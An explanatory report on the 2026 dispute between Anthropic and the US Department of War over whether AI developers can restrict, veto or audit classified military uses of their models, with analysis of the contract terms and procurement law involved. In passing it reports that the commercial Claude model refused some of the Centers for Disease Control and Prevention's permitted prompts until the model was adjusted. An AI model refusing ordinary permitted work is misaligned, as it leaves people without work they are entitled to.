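# Can a private AI company veto or audit classified military uses of its model?

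## What does it mean for a company to veto or audit a classified use of its model?

American military and intelligence agencies run private companies' AI models on classified networks, the closed computer systems that carry secret government information. These are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company can usually watch for misuse by ordinary customers and cut off offenders, but it mostly can't do either on a classified network.

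In early 2026 that gap led to a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War (the US administration's name since September 2025 for the Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon). Anthropic wanted to bar the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets with no human involved. The department would accept only the limits set by law. Its officials accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Anthropic denied this, and much of the dispute was about what each side meant by "veto".

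### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Usually, a developer trains the model, a cloud host runs it on its own servers, and a prime contractor (the company that contracts directly with the government) builds it into a product. An intelligence analyst or military planner then uses that product.

Claude took this route in November 2024. Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon Web Services hosted it, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with mainly government and defence customers, offered it to military and spy agencies. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that customers worked inside Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and reached Claude through SageMaker, an Amazon service for running AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that a 2013 partnership with the intelligence community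 had opened Amazon's cloud to classified material, and that the billions Amazon invested in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 helped the start-up enter classified work.

The Palantir system that carried Claude was rated Impact Level 6, according to Axios's *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Impact Levels are the Pentagon's grades for cloud services, based mainly on how sensitive the data is. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines them in its security guide, *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025). Levels 2, 4 and 5 are for unclassified data, and Level 6 is for data up to secret, one step below top secret. A Level 6 service must run on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the provider's other systems, and users reach it over SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network, or another approved private circuit. The intelligence community offers its own approved clouds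 for data above secret. The Pentagon also uses "Impact Level 7" in announcements, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

Approval takes two steps. DISA first judges whether a cloud service is secure enough to hold the department's data at a given level. An official on the customer's side then accepts the risk of the particular use. Both steps concern the safety of the data, and neither gives a model's developer any say over the mission. The company that holds the government contract is responsible for the services beneath it and must write the security requirements into its subcontracts.

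Anthropic's own limits were also passed on by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought over the dispute, that the department's "platform partners" had agreed to a usage policy for military work. The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through those partners from March 2025. Anthropic had no part in deployment after it provided the model. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a Top Secret facility clearance, the government's finding that a company may hold or work with classified information up to that level. Anthropic's inability to see how the department used Claude was therefore not due to the lack of a company clearance.

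Other suppliers have since largely replaced Claude. In February 2026 Claude was still the only AI model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. By September about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces. Claude's route is the best documented, but a rival's model may run on different servers under different terms.

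### What the models do there

The Pentagon has not published the full range of uses, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Its description of the May agreements, in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, is vague: the models will "streamline data synthesis" and "augment warfighter decision-making". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), listing intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

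Press reports go further. US forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. During the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Olson (2026) cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

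It is unclear how close that brought the model to the choice of targets. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for finding targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on, a sophisticated interface that ties Maven's other modules together and makes no targeting recommendations directly. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes a larger role. It says that Claude's merger with Maven in late 2024 gave users "enhanced targeting options", and that commanders can have the combined system draw up target lists and rank them by strategic importance. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, since Klare credits the lists to the combined system and not to Claude alone. But they don't show what share of a target list,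 if any, came from the language model. A developer that could read every prompt sent to its model, but nothing else in Maven, would face the same difficulty.

In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the department was running Claude or any other leading model inside an autonomous weapon, the use at the centre of the dispute.

### The dispute up to 3 March 2026

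US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had awarded it a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same limit.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

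On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

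At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

The formal determinations are dated 3 March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth made one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement statute, and the other under a 2018 procurement security law. The California district court ruled the first unlawful in August, and a federal appeals court upheld the second on 25 September.

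### Kinds of veto, kinds of audit

The mildest form of what people call a veto is a *use restriction*, a contract or policy term that forbids a class of uses in advance. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans is an example. The developer refuses once, when it agrees to the terms. After that, the customer's own staff judge whether a given task falls under the ban.

*Case-by-case approval* is a right to approve or refuse a particular operation or exception in advance. The Pentagon says Anthropic wanted this. In a court declaration, Michael described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its red lines.

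A *technical veto* is the power to stop a use through the model or its hosting, by training the model to refuse it, blocking it with filters or shutting the model off. The clearest example in the court record is civilian. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

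A company can have one of these without the others. Anthropic had a use restriction but no technical means of enforcing it, and the California district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". A technical veto can also block work that both the customer and the developer want done, which is roughly what happened at the disease-control agency.

An *audit* is a check after the fact, using logs or other records, of whether the customer kept to the agreed terms. The auditor could be the developer or someone else, such as Congress, an inspector general or a court. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, and a developer's audit could start from those scores, but Anthropic has no access to them. In February 2026 a letter asked congressional committees to make the Pentagon report regularly on its use of AI in classified systems, according to Axios' *Congress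 urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Such reports would be a weak form of audit because the Pentagon would be writing about itself, but they would go to people with the power to demand more.

An audit does not by itself stop any use of the model. Its effect depends on what the auditor can do about a problem, and a developer that found one in classified logs could not simply publish it. Without some audit, though, the developer has to take the customer's word that it is following a use restriction.

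*Visibility* is the wider term. It covers any access a developer has to prompts, outputs, logs or summaries of use. Anthropic had very little visibility. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, after the Maduro raid, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern.

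### Which veto the two sides meant

Pentagon officials described the dispute as one over control of military operations. On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026). The next day Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true objective was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In March the department added that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

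Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic's two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He had said the week before that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

Hegseth was describing case-by-case approval, while Amodei was describing a use restriction. The written terms better support Amodei's description. The California district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over the operational decision chain beyond the usage policies themselves. The Pentagon's complaint is stronger on exceptions, where the two sides disagree about what Anthropic offered.

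Albergotti reports that at the December meeting, Michael asked Amodei whether the ban on autonomous weapons would prevent Claude from helping to stop a missile attack on the United States. People familiar with the administration's side say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic calls this "patently false" and says that every draft of its contract language allowed missile defence. The date is also uncertain, as The Philadelphia Inquirer places the exchange in January.

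The two versions describe different kinds of veto. If the contract itself exempts missile defence, the ban remains a use restriction and the military doesn't need to ask the company for permission. If exceptions come only on request, the ban becomes case-by-case approval, which the military would have to seek during a missile attack, when there is little time to wait. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Vague wording raises a similar problem. Axios reported that Pentagon officials complained to Anthropic of grey areas that made its terms unworkable. Somebody has to decide whether a doubtful case falls under a ban, and if the vendor decides, it effectively has an approval right. With Claude, the department decided in practice, because Anthropic could neither see the task nor block it.

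The government's written case for the first designation, a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, did not distinguish between the different kinds of veto. Michael objected to use restrictions, specifically terms of service that bound the department more tightly than the law does. Michael also alleged that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and warned that the company could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Such interference would be a technical veto, and a serious one if the company had the means, but that danger has little bearing on whether a developer may write a ban on mass surveillance into a contract.

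## What do the agreements say about permitted uses and inspection?

Very little of the contract language is public. OpenAI has published a few paragraphs of its agreement with the Department of War. Anthropic's terms have come out mainly through court records, and Google's through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. For xAI and most of the companies that signed in May 2026, the public has only a phrase or two and no contract text. Some apparent differences between the companies' agreements may therefore reflect differences in which terms became public.

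### The order to write "any lawful use" into contracts

The Department of War (2026) set out its position in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Hegseth dated 9 January. Most of it is about adopting AI quickly, but near the end Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

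The memorandum contains no model clause and no definition of "lawful". In principle, a vendor that accepts such a term gives up its own list of forbidden uses, leaving only the limits set by the Constitution, statutes, the law of war and other binding rules. Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard the department applies to force in general.

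It is less clear whether the department's own policies count as law for this purpose. A policy directive binds officials, but the department can rewrite it. The same memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", and Hegseth listed testing and certification rules among the obstacles to remove. He didn't mention the department's policy on autonomous weapons, but the board may be able to waive that too, because it is not a statute.

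Hegseth gave vendors no right to inspect anything, but he told the department's AI office to measure how much people use each system and how it affects missions. The department will therefore have some usage data, collected for its own purposes.

### Anthropic's two bans and the drafts that followed

Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the usage policy that the department's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court did not mention any right for Anthropic to inspect prompts or logs.

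Amodei defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Anthropic defended the surveillance ban out of worry that AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove the objection to weapons use, but it would probably make the surveillance problem worse.

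From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Some of the emails became public in the litigation, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) describes several. Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. The missile defence exemption that Anthropic says it offered depends on that distinction.

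On 26 February Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He pointed out that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to follow the law would not prevent Claude from being used for it. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson similarly said that the latest wording had made "virtually no progress" and included legalese that would let the department disregard the safeguards.

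Pentagon spokesman Parnell responded that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. By his account, a contractual ban would not have stopped the department from doing anything it wanted to do. But the two sides seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Parnell was talking about surveillance that the law already forbids, while Amodei also had in mind surveillance that the law allows.

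One reported change to the draft suggests what those were. According to Circlo, a website relaying a Financial Times report, defence officials asked Anthropic to strike a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", and Amodei told colleagues that this phrase addressed his main concern. Government agencies can buy large commercial datasets, such as phone location records, without the warrant they would need to collect the same data directly. A language model makes it much easier to search such data for individuals. The account is second-hand, though it fits the emails.

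The two sides may have been close to agreement by the end. On 4 March, a day after the date on the formal supply chain determination, Michael wrote to Amodei that his lawyers had looked at Anthropic's last draft and "I think we are very close here". The court noted that the email appears to have had updated contract language attached. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported three weeks later that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had nearly reached a deal. But the same article gave Hegseth's bottom line as "all lawful uses", and that phrase could account for the whole disagreement if it decides whether the company's limits can go beyond the law.

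### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the longest published text from these agreements. The company posted it on 28 February, the day after it reached the deal and Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also quotes what it calls the relevant contract language, which is narrower than the red lines in several places.

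The opening clause lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The department decides its own operational requirements, and the published text doesn't identify the protocols, so these qualifications give OpenAI little basis for objecting to a use.

Under the weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause forbids nothing where no such rule requires human control. The main rule is DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to a Department of War summary, the 2023 version requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

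The directive's standard is human judgment, and it does not ban autonomous weapons. The standard in OpenAI's contract is human control. A government lawyer could argue that a commander who launches a weapon after weighing the risks has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own target, and that no rule requires more. Anthropic's ban would have covered that weapon, but OpenAI's contract might not. OpenAI argues, however, that its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the weapon itself.

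The contract also cites the directive in requiring that any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems go through rigorous verification, validation and testing in realistic conditions before deployment. The department can still field a weapon, but this requirement limits how it does so.

The clause on OpenAI's third red line likewise bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where the same laws and policies "require approval by a human decisionmaker". The quoted language does not mention social credit. If no law or policy requires a human to approve a decision, this clause does not stop the department from automating it.

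The original text's surveillance terms require the handling of private information to comply with existing rules, including the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and Executive Order 12333 (which governs intelligence agencies). The system may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents). The word "unconstrained" weakens the promise considerably, since almost any official programme has some constraint. The text also prohibits using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military as police, and other laws permit it.

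On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added stronger language that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons or nationals. Another sentence records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This bears directly on the problem Amodei had raised. If the sentence means what it appears to mean, the department has agreed not to use OpenAI's models for monitoring that the law may otherwise allow.

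The amendment's wording leaves doubt about how much surveillance the ban covers, for two reasons. First, it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and the department could argue that these words limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The reference to commercial data weakens that argument, because it would have little purpose if the ban did not cover lawful purchases. Second, the amendment uses the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An analyst who searches a huge dataset for foreign agents and also collects data on thousands of Americans may not have broken the clause, and Anthropic had said that accidental over-collection was one of its fears.

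The Pentagon accepted this language within days of the collapse of its talks with Anthropic, perhaps because the restriction depends on purpose. OpenAI's sentence forbids using purchased data to deliberately track Americans, while the phrase that officials reportedly wanted removed from Anthropic's draft seems to have covered analysis of bulk data regardless of purpose. It is hard to be sure without the full Anthropic draft.

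OpenAI also reports the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. That would exclude some of the agencies most likely to use it for surveillance. But the promise appears in OpenAI's description, not in the contract language it quotes.

OpenAI writes that it will run its own safety stack (the filters, classifiers and monitoring around the model), that security-cleared OpenAI staff will be "in the loop", and that this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. None of the quoted clauses gives OpenAI a right to read prompts, keep logs or question users, though the unpublished parts of the agreement may. A later section covers whether the safety stack could verify compliance on a classified network.

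### What a limit tied to existing law adds

A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids still makes an unlawful use a breach of contract. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, but it is unclear whether a company could enforce that against the military. The clause may also make officials more careful, since they have acknowledged the rules in writing to someone outside the government.

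A company whose contract prohibits only unlawful uses gives up its own judgment about which uses to allow. Government lawyers decide first whether an operation is lawful, and the contractor may never see their reasoning. A ban that applies regardless of legality, such as Anthropic's on "mass surveillance," leaves room for dispute about what that term means, but the company can object to a use without having to show that it was illegal.

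A limit tied to law can also change when the law changes, unless the contract refers to the law as it stood on a certain date. OpenAI says its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change in law or policy would not loosen the limits.

The published wording only partly supports this. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, so the testing requirement probably stays tied to that version. The sentence on human control has no date and refers to what department policy "requires". The surveillance clauses refer to "applicable" laws and directives. They name some statutes by year, but lawyers routinely cite a statute by its year of enactment even after Congress has amended it. An unpublished clause may tie all of these references to particular versions. On the published wording alone, a new directive that required less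 human control would probably weaken the weapons clause too.

Some of the underlying rules are easier to change than others. Congress would have to amend the surveillance statutes, but a president can replace an executive order, and the department can revise its own Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to that directive within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that.

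A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Hegseth, asking what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. No revised text appears to be public yet.

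Congress could make the standard harder to remove. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A contract that follows the law would then rest on a statute, which the department could not rewrite on its own, though the standard would be as flexible as it is now.

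The White House memorandum may also make the rest of OpenAI's deal harder to maintain. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that this settles who controls a deployed system in the government's favor. The directive is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over a safety stack, at least if that stack can block requests. Neither party has said publicly whether the February terms changed because of the memorandum.

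### Google's terms, as reported

The Information reported that Google's late April 2026 agreement lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters could not verify the report, but a source confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The full details of the contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so even Google's employees may be unable to check the leaked phrases against the original.

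Two provisions of Google's agreement with the government matter most. The parties agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, which covers choosing targets, and that it "should not be used for" these purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post, which quotes the same story.

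If the leak is accurate, Google has expressly disclaimed any veto over lawful decisions. On paper, it could still object to an unlawful one, but it would first have to learn of the decision, and the quoted language doesn't settle who decides what is lawful.

The clause on surveillance and weapons has other weaknesses. Contract drafters normally use "shall" or "will" for a duty, so a court could read "should not" as only a shared hope. The qualification about human oversight also seems to apply to both activities, in which case the clause does not rule out mass surveillance of Americans as long as a suitable person supervises it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

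Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to the same reports. Both companies accept every lawful purpose, but OpenAI says it keeps control of its filters, which is the biggest known difference between the two agreements. Nobody has reported any right for Google to inspect what the Pentagon does with its models.

The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. The reported contract doesn't limit the Pentagon to these uses. The spokesperson for Google's government business told The Information that the new deal amended an existing contract, so older terms that haven't become public may still apply.

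### xAI and the May agreements

Even less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Washington Examiner, xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified use when Google signed. *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) reports that xAI takes part through SpaceX, on terms that allow "any lawful use". Neither the contract text nor any statement of uses that xAI bars is public.

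The Pentagon's announcement of 1 May covered SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and five newcomers. The Pentagon gave the purpose as "lawful operational use" and published no contract language. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* noted that this was the standard at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. The phrase shows what the Pentagon would accept, but it doesn't rule out side terms like those of OpenAI, which is one of the companies covered.

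Some of the contracts may not have been final that day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract while others were still finalising the details. The companies also supply different things. Curry describes Amazon and Microsoft as infrastructure providers and SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA as sources of models. A cloud host's contract may deal more with security and uptime than with permitted uses of a model, and any limits set by the model's developer could be in a separate agreement.

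In February, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google's contract, as reported, is worded differently.

### The General Services Administration's draft clause

The most detailed public text is a clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that runs purchasing contracts many other agencies use. The clause would not govern the classified agreements that the Department of War negotiates for itself, but it is an example of an "any lawful use" rule that officials have written out in full.

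In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the vendor to retrain the model. The vendor would presumably have had to remove a filter that enforced company policy, while a refusal trained into the model might have been allowed to stay. The clause would have taken precedence over any conflicting vendor terms. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, concluded that the clause overrode vendors' safety policies.

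The draft would also have required vendors to handle government data "eyes off". This data included prompts, outputs and logs, but not technical figures such as processing times. Vendor staff could look at it only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each access. The permitted reasons did not include checking whether an agency had followed a usage policy. The government could run automated tests on the vendor's system at any time.

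Industry objected, and GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported. On 17 June, GSA published a much-changed version. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version drops the "any lawful Government purpose" licence. Under the new terms, the government could use a language model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only with its commercially available features.

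The revision was still a proposal on 3 August, the last day for comments, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). There is no public sign that GSA has adopted it since. For now, GSA, a civilian agency, has backed away from the blanket permission that the Pentagon made a condition of doing business.

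### The known terms side by side

In the table, "not public" means that the term may exist in a contract that nobody has released.

| Company | Barred uses | Who interprets the term | Inspection rights | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy in force before the dispute) | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | In practice the department, since Anthropic could not see the uses | None described | Summary by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; some emails public |
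| OpenAI | Independently directing autonomous weapons, or taking other high-stakes decisions, where existing rules require a human; intentional domestic surveillance of US persons; domestic law enforcement unless the law permits it | Not stated; the limits refer to law and department policy | No clause published; the company describes its own classifiers and cleared staff | Contract excerpts published by OpenAI |
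| Google | Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" go ahead without appropriate human oversight | Not public; Google reportedly has no veto over lawful decisions | None reported | Leaked phrases, through Reuters in 97.9 WEVE and The Jerusalem Post |
| xAI (through SpaceX) | None known beyond unlawful uses | Not public | Not public | No contract text; terms described by Curry |
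| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | None known beyond unlawful uses | Not public | Not public | No contract text; announcement by the War Department |

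## Could a company enforce a use restriction against the military?

A company can lawfully put a use restriction in a contract, and a department that accepts the restriction has to obey it. If the department breaches it, a court will usually award only money, and software vendors who sued over military misuse have won a tiny fraction of what they asked for. On a classified network, a vendor may be unable to prove the breach.

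### How procurement rules treat a vendor's terms

Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the military adds its own supplement, the DFARS. Under both, officials have long been expected to buy commercial software on the vendor's usual terms. The government began rewriting both in 2025 and renumbered some sections. The rule on software licences in the FAR's *12.212 Computer software* corresponds to section 12.107 of the rewritten *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), which military buyers have had to use since 1 February 2026 under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. The DFARS rule on software licences is still numbered 227.7202, and its current text is in the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul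 Part 27*.

Under DFARS 227.7202, the military buys commercial software "under the licenses customarily provided to the public", unless those licences conflict with procurement law or don't meet users' needs. No standard clause adds to the rights in the licence, so the military has to negotiate if it wants more. Officials may not require a vendor to give up rights in its software except by mutual agreement. These rules don't make a ban on mass surveillance improper, since such a ban only limits what the vendor has licensed.

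But the exception for users' needs is broad. An official who thinks a restriction would interfere with those needs can reject the licence and buy from someone else. Hegseth in effect made that decision in advance in January, when he ordered "any lawful use" language put into every AI contract. His order is in tension with the rule against making vendors give up rights, but the department can answer that it is only choosing what to buy.

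These rules cover software that a company developed for, or regularly sells to, customers outside government, including versions that need only minor modification. Claude clearly qualifies. Claude Gov probably does too, but the department could argue that Anthropic's changes were more than minor. For other software, the department relies on standard sets of rights that cover matters such as copying and disclosure but not what the software is used for, so a company would have to negotiate any ban on particular uses as a special term.

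Much military AI work falls outside the procurement rules. Congress lets the department sign "other transaction" agreements, mainly for research and prototypes, in which the two sides negotiate nearly all the terms. Anthropic's July 2025 award was one of these agreements. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people at AI firms and concluded that they prefer flexible, negotiated agreements of this kind.

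A developer can use that freedom to ask for terms that a standard contract lacks, such as a right to inspect logs or to suspend supply after a breach. But the statutory process for contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so the parties have to write their own dispute process. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most money claims against the United States, could probably hear a claim for breach of such an agreement, though there are few decisions to go by.

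### When the developer is only a subcontractor

Often the developer has no contract with the government. Michael's memorandum of 2 March, as the Northern District of California quoted it, referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Generally, only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it. A subcontractor with a complaint about the military normally has to persuade the prime contractor to bring the claim, and the prime contractor may not want to sue its biggest customer.

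The developer could instead sue the prime contractor in an ordinary court for breaking the subcontract. Its case would be strongest if the prime contractor promised that its customers would follow the usage policy. If the prime contractor promised only to follow the policy itself, the developer would have to show that the prime contractor took part in the misuse.

The defence software rules define "contractor" to include suppliers at every level, so officials may not make a subcontractor give up rights in its software either. This protects the subcontractor during bargaining but doesn't give it a right to sue.

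Courts have sometimes found a direct link between the government and a software company that sold through a reseller. In 2024 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for government contract cases, let Avue Technologies, which had sold this way, argue that its licence was itself a contract with the government, but did not decide whether Avue was right. Anthropic could have made a similar argument, since the department knew about the usage policy and used Claude under it for almost a year.

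### Contract claims

Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, a company with a direct procurement contract must first send a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. If the claim is above $100,000, the company must certify that it is made in good faith and that the supporting data are accurate and complete as far as the company knows. The officer normally has 60 days to decide or to set a date for deciding. If the officer denies the claim or doesn't answer, the company can go to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims.

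Meanwhile, the standard terms require the company to keep performing, so a vendor that cuts off service because it suspects a breach may itself be breaking the contract. A serious enough breach by the government can release a vendor from its duties, but relying on that would be very risky for a developer that can't see how the military uses its model.

A company that wins a contract suit against the military can generally recover only money. The Court of Federal Claims cannot order the military to stop a use that breaks a contract, and other federal courts generally won't hear a contract claim against the government that asks for such an order. Damages are meant to put the company where it would have been if the government had kept its promise, but a developer whose model helped with forbidden surveillance may not have lost any money, and the department probably paid for the extra use. The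 company's reputation may suffer badly if the use becomes public, but courts rarely award damages for that in contract cases.

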